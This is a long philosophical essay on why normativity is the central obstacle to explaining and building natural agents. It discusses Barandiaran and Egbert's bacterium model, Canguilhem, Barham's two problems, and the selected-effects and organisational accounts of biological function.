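# Why normativity is the central obstacle to explaining and building natural agents

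## What makes something an agent, and what does a norm add?

A norm is a standard that a thing can meet or violate. Biological normativity means that states and actions can be better or worse for a living thing, regardless of anyone's judgement. Philosophers of biology study it because physics describes the world without such standards, yet living things are made of the same matter as everything else. Researchers in artificial life, who make simple lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry, study it because they want to build something that has it.

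The standard example is a bacterium in a sugar gradient, where the sugar grows more concentrated in one direction. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles, which points it in a new random direction. It tends to keep running while the concentration rises and to tumble when it falls. Over many runs it usually drifts towards the sugar, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis. Sometimes it heads the wrong way and starves, and then it seems natural to say that it failed. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2014), by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and the artificial-life researcher Matthew Egbert, opens by comparing this bacterium with a planet. It makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit, because if it isn't where an astronomer predicted, the astronomer made the mistake.

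Doctors have long worked with the same contrast. In *A Vital Rationalist* (2000), an English selection of his writings, the philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem quotes the anatomist Xavier Bichat as saying that the science of living bodies needs both a physiology, for health, and a pathology, for disease, while astronomy and hydraulics have no counterpart to pathology. Canguilhem adds the case of an organism that slowly poisons itself because it can no longer excrete its wastes. Every step of the poisoning obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, yet something has gone wrong for the organism. So a norm can be violated without breaking any law of nature, and we could not tell from a complete list of those laws which outcomes are failures.

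Physics once had something like norms. Aristotle held that a stone moves naturally when it falls to its proper place on the ground, and violently when it is thrown upwards. The principle of inertia made that distinction absurd, since a body in motion is indifferent to where it is going. Canguilhem argues that biology should not abandon norms in the same way, because life is not indifferent to the conditions it meets. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why life differs from a moving body in this respect.

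### Three conditions for agency

Much of what a living thing does seems to be action, whereas a planet only takes part in events. If someone runs home to get out of a storm, that is an action, but if the wind blows them home, it is an event. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes a physical sign of the difference. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and can set millions of people travelling, while moving the same bodies by outside force would take between a billion and a million billion joules. This gap in energy can't be what separates actions from events, because some events show it too, as when a spark sets off a forest fire.

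Agency has no agreed definition, as *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) notes. The most important definition for the problem of norms is in *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They reviewed the definitions then current in robotics and artificial intelligence and found that most used terms as unclear as "agent" itself. For instance, a standard textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, without explaining "perceiving" or "acting". The definitions all described a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. Barandiaran and colleagues developed this description into three conditions, which they called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

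Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does this through its metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into cell material. The network makes its own components and the membrane around them. A gas in a bottle lacks individuality because the bottle holds it together, and so do a desk, lamp and computer that somebody groups as a workplace. The general test is whether each process in the network depends on at least one of the others, enables at least one of the others, and would run down in isolation. The sugar outside feeds the network, but the network does not maintain the supply, so the sugar belongs to the environment.

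The argument that the system must draw this line itself is a regress. If something is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, then the observer must already be an individual. If she is one only because another observer treats her as one, the explanation never gets started. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) still presents the condition in these terms. But the regress shows only that some individuals must define themselves, not that every agent must. The line can also be hard to find. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) points to agents whose thinking extends into their environment, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the surroundings that depend on the agent, such as a burrow, count as part of it.

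Interactional asymmetry means that the system, and not only the environment, modulates the exchange between them. One might suppose that an agent is whatever supplies the energy for a movement. A gliding bird is the counterexample: the wind does nearly all the work, and yet the bird is flying somewhere. One might look instead for statistical influence, and check whether changes in the system regularly come before changes around it. But a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it spend almost the whole descent in the same physical situation, and statistics would hardly tell them apart. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causation. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions under which they affect each other. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

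- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q, and only during some interval T

The equations for S and E are symmetric in that each changes in response to the other. The asymmetry comes from Δp, the change that the system's own state makes to one of the conditions of the exchange. The diver's legs make such a change for a moment at the edge, when they swap solid ground for free fall; after that, gravity determines the motion. A bacterium does it whenever it changes the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that drive it, and so changes how much sugar it will meet next. A cell undergoing passive osmosis, in which molecules seep across its membrane, does not change the conditions in this way. An admitted weakness of this account is that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as another variable.

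That still does not rule out the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease. The person is an individual and the movement comes from her own body, yet nobody would call the tremor something she does, because it is not governed by any norm of hers. Normativity means the system modulates the exchange according to its own norms, so what it does can succeed or fail. For the bacterium, the norms come from its chemistry. Some molecules feed the reaction network, others poison it or degrade the membrane, and swimming up the gradient brings the cell more of what it needs.

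A norm can also be present without agency. A kitten's body needs to stay within a certain range of temperature, and when its mother warms it the norm is satisfied, but the mother is the one acting. Barandiaran and Almendros, in *Transforming Agency* (2024), make the same point about someone in a nurse's care, who is a patient and to that extent not an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues sort their cases like this:

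| Case | Marks itself off? | Modulates the exchange? | Does the exchange answer to its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism helps steer it towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

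An agent, on this definition, is a self-maintaining organisation that regulates its exchange with its environment according to norms set by its own conditions of survival. A system maintains itself when its activity keeps up the conditions of its own existence. A tornado does this a little, since its whirling pattern helps to keep itself going, and it also affects its surroundings. But Barandiaran observes that a tornado can do nothing to survive when the weather changes.

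Barandiaran and colleagues say they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all the conditions without being an agent. This is an intuition, and someone who thinks agency requires beliefs or consciousness will not share it. But the inclusion of a norm depends less on the choice of definition than this suggests. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* bases its rival definition on minimal notions of representation and modelling, and it also includes normativity.

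### Whose norm is it?

Artefacts have norms as well. A coffee machine can work well or badly, and it can break. But Barandiaran and Egbert point out that what counts as broken depends on the designer's specifications, the setting or the user's intentions, and not on anything in the machine alone. If a machine still heats water but no longer pushes it through the coffee, the same machine is broken for someone who wants an espresso and fine for someone who wants tea. Its norm is a derived norm, one that a system has only because a designer, user or observer applies it. An intrinsic norm is one that the system's own organisation fixes. For example, a torn membrane is bad for a bacterium regardless of what anyone wants to use the bacterium for.

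The distinction does not simply follow the line between natural and artificial things. Organisms can be subject to derived norms. For example, a yeast that thrives in the vat but spoils the beer is bad only by the brewer's standard. Barandiaran and Egbert write only that the norms of artificial systems have "thus far" always come from designers, users or observers. The definition does not rule out a built system with intrinsic norms, though Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models have them.

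Work on natural agents has two aims. To naturalise agency is to explain it using only what the natural sciences can accept. To synthesise an agent is to build a system that has agency, in chemistry, in a robot or in software. Both aims test the same understanding, and each can reveal flaws that the other may miss. An explanation can rely on a word like "need" without explaining it, and trying to build something that has needs will expose the gap. A robot can look purposeful because its designer wrote the purpose in, and trying to explain its agency will expose that. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed that a successful definition of agency should apply almost automatically to a natural system, or to a mathematical model whose variables carry no labels. Someone using the definition should be able to find the boundary between system and environment, work out the norms, and decide whether the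 system is an agent. They did not claim to have met this standard, but they did draw a practical rule for modellers that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency.

The norms at issue here are biological. Epistemic norms (how to reach and justify beliefs), moral norms (how people ought to treat each other) and social norms (such as the rule against lying) raise further problems, and conflating them with biological norms causes confusion. In the biological sense, finding a warm lung is good for a tuberculosis bacterium whether or not anyone approves. Canguilhem distinguishes social norms in another way. The needs and norms of a lizard or a stickleback show in the fact that it lives naturally in its habitat. A single member of a human society, however, can challenge that society's norms, which is a sign that they do not belong to the society as a whole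 in the way that an animal's norms belong to the animal. Barandiaran and Egbert set aside epistemic and moral norms, along with most of the debate about deriving an "ought" from an "is", because simple organisms are easier to experiment on and to model. They hope that the simple case will help with the harder ones, but do not commit to the strong thesis that human agency is only a more complicated version of a bacterium's.

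### Establishing a norm and following one

Canguilhem rejected the idea that biologists could derive an organism's norms from statistics, with "normal" meaning average and "pathological" meaning far from it. Diabetes shows why. The physiologist Claude Bernard had found that healthy blood always contains sugar, and that sugar spills into the urine only when its level in the blood passes a threshold. He concluded that diabetes is a normal process turned up too high, with no sharp break between health and illness. Canguilhem accepted the measurements but denied that a measurement alone can establish that more is *too much*. Laboratory figures get that meaning from the clinic, where there is a patient for whom the higher level is worse.

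Canguilhem held that the standard comes from the living thing itself. People usually call a judgement normative when it assesses a fact against a norm. He thought such judgements were secondary to whatever sets the norm, and kept the fullest sense of "normative" for "that which establishes norms". He argued that life is normative in this sense because even the simplest organism takes some things in and expels others. He anticipated the charge that this projects human values onto microbes, and replied that human norms would be inexplicable if nothing like them existed in rudimentary form in the rest of life. His reply gives a reason to look for norms in simple organisms, but doesn't explain the mechanism behind them.

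Barandiaran and Egbert take from Canguilhem a distinction between norm-establishing and norm-following. Norm-establishing processes determine what is good or bad for a system, and norm-following behaviour moves the system towards what is good for it. In the bacterium, metabolism establishes the norms by making sugar a food and some other molecule a poison, and the bacterium follows them by running and tumbling. A system can also establish a norm without following it, as when the kitten's body establishes a norm of warmth but its own behaviour, in that example, does nothing to meet it. A scientific account of agency needs to cover both and explain how they connect.

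By 2014 this line of thought had a long history but very little mathematics. Barandiaran and Egbert found its arguments convincing, though they thought notions such as "identity", "precariousness" and "need" were still too undeveloped to yield a clear scientific idea of normative action. They built a small model of a cell to make some of these notions precise. Even so, they concluded that normativity was one of the central challenges to naturalising and synthesising natural agents, and that a fruitful theory scientists could formalise and model would require further progress.

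## Why is the norm harder to explain than the rest of agency?

Someone studying a bacterium can look for the first two conditions for agency: processes that keep one another going, and moments when the cell's own state changes its exchange with its surroundings. Both can be hard to establish, but they concern what happens, whereas a norm concerns what ought to happen. It isn't obvious what anyone could observe to settle that.

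### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume pointed out that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements that only describe what is. Suppose a biologist knows that a bacterium is running out of sugar and will die without more, and that the nearest sugar lies to its left. It doesn't follow that the bacterium ought to go left. To conclude that, she needs another premise, such as that surviving is good for the bacterium, and that premise already contains a norm.

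Moss and Nicholson (2012), in *On nature and normativity*, describe a dilemma for philosophers. Widening the idea of nature to include norms separates it from natural science and moves it towards dualism, the view that reality contains two fundamentally different kinds of thing. But an idea of nature that stays close to natural science tends to leave norms out.

Hume's point is narrower than this, though, because it concerns only which conclusions follow from which premises. Statements about paper and ink also imply nothing about inflation without a premise that connects the two, but that doesn't make inflation supernatural. So a naturalist needs a principle that connects an organism's chemistry with its norms, and Hume's argument doesn't rule one out.

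Barandiaran and Egbert draw a possible explanation of norms from Immanuel Kant. As they read him, the norms for a thing come from what makes it possible, not from what it happens to do. Truthfulness is a norm of communication in language, for example, because nobody could communicate that way if everybody lied all the time. They apply the same reasoning to cells. If a cell bursts above 57°C because it cannot release its waste fast enough, staying below 57°C is a condition of its existence. Nobody chose that limit, which depends on the cell's reaction rates.

 

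The 57°C limit is a measurable property of the particular cell. It differs from what the cell does, since a cell at 56°C may be getting hotter. The naturalist can therefore state a conditional norm, that the cell must stay below 57°C if it is to go on existing.

Wayne Christensen notes in *Natural sources of normativity* (2012) that the rules of chess must hold for there to be a game of chess, but that they provide a standard for evaluation only together with something else, such as an agreement to play. Similarly, a bacterium must meet certain conditions if it is to stay alive, but it has made no agreement to stay alive, so we still need to explain what makes those conditions a standard for it.

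Everything has conditions of existence. A rock stays a rock only below its melting point, and its shape affects how fast it weathers, yet nobody thinks a slowly weathering rock is doing well. Defenders of the Kantian reply answer that organisms, unlike rocks, work to maintain the conditions they need to exist.

Present-day theorists who ground norms in an organism's organisation can't take their justification from Kant. He discussed purposes in nature in the second part of his *Critique of Judgment*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* dates to 1790. According to Moss and Nicholson, he regarded purposiveness as something we must presuppose to think about organisms, not as an objective fact about them. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that these theorists have reinterpreted his idea of a natural purpose in a way that partly goes against his own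 view.

### Room for error

Conditions of existence are also hard to treat as norms, because something must be able to violate a norm and still exist. If a cell violates a condition of its existence and bursts, no cell remains to be doing badly.

Fix's *The Error Condition* separates descriptive principles from normative ones by where the mistake lies when something doesn't conform to them. If fruit fell faster than the law of gravity allows, the physicists would be mistaken about the law. But when someone drives on the left on Route 66, the driver is in error, and nobody corrects the American traffic code. A principle is normative for someone's action only if that person can err with respect to it. This complements the more familiar requirement that "ought" implies "can", which says the person must also be able to succeed.

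This rules out the simplest way to naturalise a norm, which is to identify it with whatever the system does. Christensen gives the example of a toad, whose brain responds to a long, dark shape moving horizontally as if it were a worm. Scientists can trigger the same response in the laboratory with a dummy. If the brain signal represents whatever it correlates with, then it represents both worms and dummies, and the toad makes no mistake when it responds to a dummy. We could say that the signal is *supposed* to indicate worms, but then we would have to explain what "supposed" means.

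An intrinsic norm has to come from the system itself, and the system must still be able to violate it. Error is easier to explain when the standard comes from outside. A collector can decide that rocks ought to be round and judge most of them defective, but that norm is derived and doesn't matter to the rock.

The philosopher Douglas Lavin saw a possible contradiction here in the case of human action. If an agent's nature includes the capacity to violate a principle just as much as the capacity to follow it, then its nature doesn't commit it to following the principle any more than to violating it. Fix adds that the agent's principle would then amount to "do or do not do A", which nobody can violate.

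Fix's answer is that getting something wrong is exercising badly the same capacity we use to get it right. If someone adds 36 and 18 and writes down 2, she has exercised her capacity for addition badly, not a separate capacity for wrong addition. The standard depends on which capacity she is exercising, since 2 would have been correct if she had been dividing. In the same way, a bacterium that swims away from food has exercised its capacity for finding food badly, and needn't also have a capacity for starving.

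This seems right about the form an intrinsic norm must take, but it doesn't show where a naturalist could find one. Fix distinguishes capacities from vulnerabilities by whether the organism can exercise the potential well or badly. By this test, swimming is a capacity, while a person's potential to be blown up by a bomb is a vulnerability. But to apply the test to a cell, we must already know what "well" and "badly" mean for it, which is what we were trying to explain.

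### Barham's two problems

James Barham's *Normativity, agency, and life* (2012) divides the task of explaining norms into two problems. The scope problem is to determine which things norms apply to. The ground problem is to explain how norms can exist at all in the world that natural science describes.

Barham answers the scope problem by claiming that norms apply literally to all organisms and to nothing else. The argument starts from several ideas: need, value, purpose, well-being, having a reason to act, and the "ought" in "you ought to use a hammer to pound nails". Barham claims that if one of these applies to something, they all do. If a thing has needs, some parts of its surroundings are good for it and others are bad. If some are good, it has something to pursue, and so a purpose. If it has a purpose, there are things it ought to do to achieve that purpose. Together these ideas make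 up the idea of an agent. Plants and bacteria clearly have needs, so Barham concludes that the other ideas apply to them too.

This relies heavily on ordinary speech, in which people apply such words to many things. As Barham acknowledges, they also say that a car needs petrol and that its driver should fill it up. Biologists sometimes avoid the language of needs by saying that a bacterium follows an attractant gradient. Barham replies that this is the real metaphor, because sugar doesn't pull on a bacterium as a magnet pulls on iron filings. That's a fair point about the word "attractant", but a car also moves under its own power.

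Barham also quotes the sceptical philosopher Lenman, who describes a greenhouse full of plants. Some are healthy and likely to live long and reproduce, and others are not, but Lenman holds that there are no reasons in the greenhouse unless a person is inside it. Barham objects that Lenman assumes organisms are mechanisms to which norms don't apply, but accepts that the only effective answer would be a different account of what organisms are. Giving that account is part of the ground problem, which Barham left for a later paper.

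One can also doubt that having a need and acting always go together. A kitten warmed by its mother has a need, yet on the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues it isn't the one acting. Barham counts even involuntary breathing as something the whole organism does for a reason, so he could say that the kitten acts whenever its body regulates itself. But then we need another way to distinguish the kitten's role from its mother's.

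The ground problem is harder. For Barham, the main difficulty is explaining how something that isn't an ordinary cause or physical force can still influence events. A sugar molecule can change what happens inside a cell by binding to a receptor on its surface, but the fact that starving would be bad for the cell can't bind to anything. Yet we explain the cell's swimming by its need for food, as though the need made a difference.

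One response is to deny that norms exist. As Barham sets out the argument, the physical sciences, including chemistry and biology, are complete in all fundamentals, and our list of what exists ought to match theirs. Norms aren't on the sciences' list, so they don't exist. The argument itself contains an "ought", which should trouble anyone who accepts its conclusion. Liberal naturalists such as John McDowell reply that human life is part of nature whether or not science covers it, so norms are natural too. Barham thinks this puts norms permanently beyond science without a good reason. Barham instead believes that present-day physical science is radically incomplete and that a future science will have room for norms, but this view relies heavily on a science that doesn't exist yet.

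Barandiaran and Egbert propose a simpler solution, in which norms don't cause anything. Steel holds a bridge up, and the bridge's load limit is a fact about what would happen if more lorries drove onto it. Likewise, they treat a cell's norm as a fact about how the cell would fare under various conditions, and about what would have to change for it to survive. Nothing in the cell's current state specifies the norm.

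This removes the mystery about forces, but if the norm has no effects, we can't cite it as a cause of the bacterium's swimming, and the swimming might agree with the norm by luck. *Nature and Normativity* separates the question of whether we can legitimately evaluate what organisms do from the question of whether some of it happens because it should. Facts about survival might be enough for evaluation. To show that a cell swims towards food because it should, a theory must also connect whatever fixes the norm with whatever produces the swimming.

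### The builder's difficulty

Engineers face the same difficulty. A builder can give a robot a casing, sensors, and wheels that change what it will sense next. She can also write in a norm, such as an instruction to return to the charger when the battery falls below 20 per cent, but that threshold is her choice. The program would have run just as well if she had written 80 per cent or told the robot to avoid the charger.

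Barandiaran and Egbert complain that in many models of simulated animals, the researcher sets the boundary between life and death by hand, and then studies how the animal's behaviour keeps it on the living side. Randy Beer, who works on such models, conceded that separating an animal's behaviour from its conditions of survival in this way was somewhat artificial, but he proposed to take the animal's existence for granted and study its behaviour.

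Christensen argues that good design can't be the basic source of the norm, even for artefacts. A device can match its plan exactly and still fail to work, and it can work well despite departing from the plan. Designers try to make things that will work well, so "working well" must mean something before they begin. Christensen thinks artefacts get this standard from the living systems that use them.

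We can't yet conclude that nothing built could have norms of its own, because a builder can create a limit without setting it directly. An engineer chooses the steel for a bridge, but she can't then decide how much weight it will carry. Likewise, Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction rates for their model cell, and the amount of food it needed followed from the equation. It is harder to build something for which crossing the limit is bad. A bridge's collapse is bad for the people on it, but it's hard to see how it could be bad for the bridge.

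### Is normativity the central obstacle?

Barandiaran and Egbert called normativity *one* of the central challenges, which leaves room for others. Consciousness is an obvious rival and may well be harder to explain, but an account of biological norms doesn't seem to presuppose it. As Barham mentions, shipwrecked sailors sometimes drink sea water even when they know that it will kill them. Their thirst makes them want the water, but it is still bad for them, so an organism's feelings don't always match what is good for it. Plants presumably feel nothing, and drought is bad for them too. Someone who thinks that nothing can be good or bad for a thing without feelings will disagree, and for them consciousness is the real obstacle. But they still have to explain what has gone wrong in a diseased plant.

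The causal power of whole agents is another candidate for the hardest part of agency to explain. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask whether an organism itself ever causes anything. They identify three threats to the idea that it does: everything it seems to do might be caused by its smallest physical constituents, by some part of it, or by the environment.

They answer the threat from parts with the example of bacterial chemotaxis. Textbook accounts suggest that a single signalling pathway, from receptor to flagellum, causes this behaviour. But the cell's metabolic state also modulates the pathway, so the same stimulus can lead to different behaviour. Against the threat from the smallest constituents, they point out that a neuron fires because its inputs reach a threshold. The exact arrangement of molecules does not make the difference, since many others would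 do equally well. They add that quantum physics leaves the next state of any system partly open. The environment influences organisms' behaviour without dictating it, because organisms are active from within.

Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria for a system that causes things as a whole. The last, agent-level normativity, requires that things be good or bad for the whole organism and not just for its parts. So on their view, whole-agent causation requires norms. But some norms don't require whole-agent causation. Warmth is good for the kitten even when the kitten does nothing to get warm, and the metabolism in Barandiaran and Egbert's model follows a deterministic equation that doesn't rely on quantum physics. Following a norm, however, is something an agent does, so a full account of it will have to explain how whole agents can do things. Still, the threat that the smallest constituents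 pose to whole-system causation applies to storms as much as to bacteria, so removing it wouldn't explain why a bacterium can fail and a storm can't.

Individuality is a stronger candidate for the hardest part of agency to explain, because nothing can be good *for* a system unless there is a system. Biologists and philosophers don't agree on what a biological individual is, as *The Whole Truth about Biological Individuality in Kant's Account of Living Nature* (2023) notes. Huneman (2023) describes a division between a Kantian approach, which sets out the conditions for being a natural purpose, and an evolutionary one, which gives natural selection a key role.

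The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that causal relations alone can't fix the boundaries of a biological system, and that we must first know the proper functions of its parts. In that case, individuality would depend on norms. Christensen replies that biologists discover what a trait evolved to do by asking how it helped an organism survive and reproduce, so they must be able to pick out the organism first. Natural selection also requires physically distinct things to act on. This reply seems persuasive, and if it's right, we need an account of individuals before we can explain norms. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that their model of a single self-amplifying reaction may be too simple to capture biological individuality.

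Individuality therefore comes first in order, but that doesn't make it the greater obstacle. Experimenters can investigate whether processes maintain one another by blocking one and watching the rest. Even if they used this method to draw a bacterium's boundary exactly, they would still have to explain why a hole in the membrane is bad for the bacterium.

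## Do an organism's norms come from its history or from its organisation?

Philosophers of biology have two main explanations of why a hole in the membrane is bad for a bacterium. On the selected-effects account, bacteria have membranes today because membranes held their ancestors together, so a leaking membrane fails at the job that explains why it is there. On the organisational account, the membrane holds in the chemicals that keep rebuilding the cell, including the membrane itself, so a leak threatens the whole cell.

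We can judge both accounts by the same three requirements. An organism must be able to violate the norm and still exist. The norm must be the organism's own, not one that a designer, user or observer applies to it. And the norm must bear on what happens now, because biologists use norms to explain events. For example, Bauer (2015) notes in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations* that biologists might say an eagle caught a fawn because the fawn hid badly.

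Most of the debate is about functions, meaning what the parts of an organism are for. A function is a norm for a part. If hearts are for pumping blood, a heart that doesn't pump is failing. Bauer warns against assuming that every natural norm is a function. For instance, a standard pronunciation can spread through an isolated community without serving any purpose. Whether a norm for the heart is also a norm for the animal is a separate question.

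### Functions as selected effects

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. On this view, hearts are there because they pump blood. As Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) recount in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, critics questioned whether this kind of explanation was scientifically valid. A heart has to exist before it can pump, so its own pumping can't have brought it into existence.

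Ruth Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander avoid this problem by looking at earlier hearts. Your ancestors' hearts pumped, which helped your ancestors to survive and have children, and so helped to spread the genes for making hearts. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) gives a rough definition with two alternatives. A thing has the function F if it meets either of these conditions:

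- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the features it has copied from them, and it exists because they did F.
- It is the product of something that has the function F, and that normally does F by producing things like it.

The second condition covers novelties. When a cuttlefish displays a pattern that none of its ancestors did, the pattern can still have the function of hiding it, because the mechanism in its skin that produces patterns has the function of hiding the animal. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), says more simply that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, and presumably always have, but this isn't one of their functions because the noise didn't help our ancestors to survive.

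The selected-effects account explains failure clearly. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but earlier hearts did pump, so pumping is still its function. Millikan contrasts this account with Robert Cummins's definition, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Cummins held that something can function as a pump only if it can pump, so his definition doesn't allow for a heart that ought to pump but can't. It also arguably gives clouds a function, because they supply the rain in the water cycle, although a cloud that doesn't rain hasn't failed at anything. On the selected-effects account, clouds have no function, because they aren't copies of earlier clouds that spread by raining.

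It is less clear that the norm is the organism's own. Nobody chose it, so it isn't derived like the coffee machine's, but the way the organism works now doesn't determine it either. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), complain that natural selection has taken over the designer's role. We judge a heart by what selection favoured in other animals long ago, much as we judge a watch by its maker's plan.

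Millikan might not see this as a defect. In *Biofunctions*, she uses "normative" to mean only that there is a measure from which something can depart, not that departing from it is bad. A diseased heart departs from the measure. This is also bad for the patient, but the history of hearts doesn't establish that.

Christensen and Bickhard show that the selected-effects account leaves out how serious a dysfunction is. It counts both total heart failure and mild short sight as dysfunctions because both depart from what selection favoured, and it gives no grounds for calling one worse than the other. Yet heart failure kills, while a short-sighted monkey may get by if it listens harder and watches how its companions react to predators. A defender could reply that selection has acted more strongly on hearts than on sharp sight. But the strength of past selection reflects what mattered to the monkey's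 ancestors, and this monkey's troubles depend on its own surroundings.

### Can a norm depend on the past?

Critics pointed out that William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood in the seventeenth century, knew what hearts were for without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O, and isn't meant to describe what people have in mind when they talk about functions. People could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry. Neander thinks it is a mistake to give up on analysing the concept. She defends the account as an analysis of what modern biologists mean by "function", which need not match what Harvey meant.

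Millikan herself raises a harder case, a double with no history. Suppose scattered molecules come together by chance and form an exact copy of you. The copy's heart has no ancestors, so on her definition pumping blood isn't its function. Its eyes aren't for seeing, and scratching an itch has no function either. Many people find this absurd, because the double's heart does everything yours does.

She answers that the double's heart is like fool's gold. It would deceive even experts into thinking it has a function, but it has none. In the real world, nothing remotely as complex as a human body has ever arisen without the right history, so present structure is a completely reliable sign of function. But it is only a sign, just as red litmus paper is a sign of acidity and not what acidity consists in.

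A theoretical definition probably needn't match our intuitions about imaginary cases, but the comparison with gold doesn't quite work. A chemist can test a sample and show that fool's gold is a different substance, whereas no test could tell the double's heart from yours. History alone does matter for some things, since a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, but that is because people have agreed to treat banknotes in a certain way. If the double's heart stopped, the double would die just as you would if yours stopped, and it is hard to believe that this would be bad for you but not for the double.

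Another objection, from Christensen and Bickhard, is that selection depends on a more basic kind of norm, so it can't be where norms first come from. The first animal with a patch of skin slightly more sensitive to light than its parents' skin might avoid predators better, and selection would then begin to favour the patch. The patch would have no selected function yet, because none of the animal's ancestors had it. But it would already be useful, and "useful" is a normative word, since whatever is useful is good in some way.

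Christensen and Bickhard report one defence: almost anything could be useful in some circumstances, so the only systematic way to understand usefulness is to look back at what selection has favoured. They answer that if usefulness had no pattern, selection couldn't have produced anything. Denying that selection requires usefulness seems a better defence. Selection requires only that animals with the patch left more descendants because they had it, which is a causal fact with no norm in it. This frees the account from contradiction, but its defenders then have to explain why leaving more descendants in the past should create a standard for anything in the present.

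Finally, if a selected function consists in what happened to ancestors, it can't affect what happens now. The eagle catches the fawn because of where the fawn is lying and how visible it is, whatever earlier fawns did. Neander (2017) accepts in *Functional analysis and the species design* that selected functions lack this causal power, but argues that they still help physiologists explain how bodies work. For example, to explain why a patient is breathless, a doctor compares the patient's heart with one that works normally, and "normally" may mean in the way that selection favoured.

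Barandiaran and Egbert don't treat norms as causes either, so this objection must be about what we can learn from a norm. On their view, a cell's norm depends on its own reaction rates, so anyone who knows the norm knows something about how that cell will fare. Someone who knows only what earlier hearts did must also assume that the present animal works in much the same way. That assumption is nearly always true, but the way the animal works now explains how it fares.

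### From Kant to self-producing cells

The organisational account starts from Kant's idea that the parts of an organism produce and preserve one another. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant also thought that the parts of an organism depend on the whole, much as the parts of a watch depend on the watchmaker's idea of the finished watch. Nobody has such an idea when a tree grows, so he concluded that we can only judge organisms *as if* there were one. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* follows Huneman in calling the mutual production of parts "epigenesis" and the dependence on an idea of the whole "design".

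In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Jonas connected purpose with metabolism. Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of organisation more exactly and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, as a cell's metabolism does. Maturana and Varela called living systems purposeless machines and held that purposes belong to the way observers talk, as García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology*. Varela later changed his mind. In a paper with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, he drew on Jonas to argue that purpose is intrinsic to life.

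García-Valdecasas objects that autopoiesis isn't enough for purpose, because much simpler chemistry comes close to being autopoietic. In an autocatalytic set, molecules speed up one another's production, so that A helps to make B, B helps to make C, and C helps to make more A. The set keeps producing itself, but it doesn't seem to be trying to do anything. Maturana and Varela excluded such sets because they don't make their own physical boundary. García-Valdecasas replies that Varela defined life by its organisation, not its materials, so requiring a physical boundary seems arbitrary.

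This reply seems hasty. A cell's membrane matters here because the cell's own reactions produce it, which is a fact about organisation. The objection still has some force. If an autocatalytic set did make its own container, it would count as autopoietic, but we would still want to know why anything was good or bad for it.

Christensen and Bickhard tried to answer this question with their theory of autonomous systems, which do work to create the conditions for their own existence. Splitting a rock leaves two smaller rocks, but splitting a cell at an arbitrary point usually stops the work that held it together, and it falls apart into its chemicals.

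On the organisational account, norms come from the way a system's processes depend on one another. Suppose a system consists of three processes, A, B and C, and each needs something from the other two. A can run only while B and C each stay within a certain range, and B and C depend on the other processes in the same way. All three also need conditions in the environment to stay within certain ranges. The system can keep itself going only within these limits, which are its norms.

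Returning to a state after a disturbance may not be enough to make that state a norm. Bauer does require that a natural norm have a point from which things can deviate and a set-up that corrects the deviation. But Mossio and colleagues object to earlier theories based on feedback that physical systems also return to equilibrium, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Nothing happens to the marble if it gets stuck on the way, whereas a cell that strays too far from certain states ceases to exist. They take this threat to the cell's existence to show what the cell is supposed to do.

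### Closure of constraints

Organisational theorists now usually state the account in terms of constraints, and *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes this version. A constraint channels a process, such as a chemical reaction or the flow of blood, without being changed by it. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it intact.

Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the timescale. Over a few hours, your skin controls how much heat and water you lose and stays much the same. Over about a month, your body replaces the material in it, so on that timescale the skin is the product of other processes, which are channelled by other constraints.

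A copper pipe is a constraint that channels water, but the water doesn't rebuild the pipe. In an organism, each constraint depends for its existence on processes that other constraints channel. Those constraints depend on still others, and the chain of dependence eventually returns to where it began, which is called closure of constraints. The organism remains open to its surroundings, because food, oxygen and heat still flow through it.

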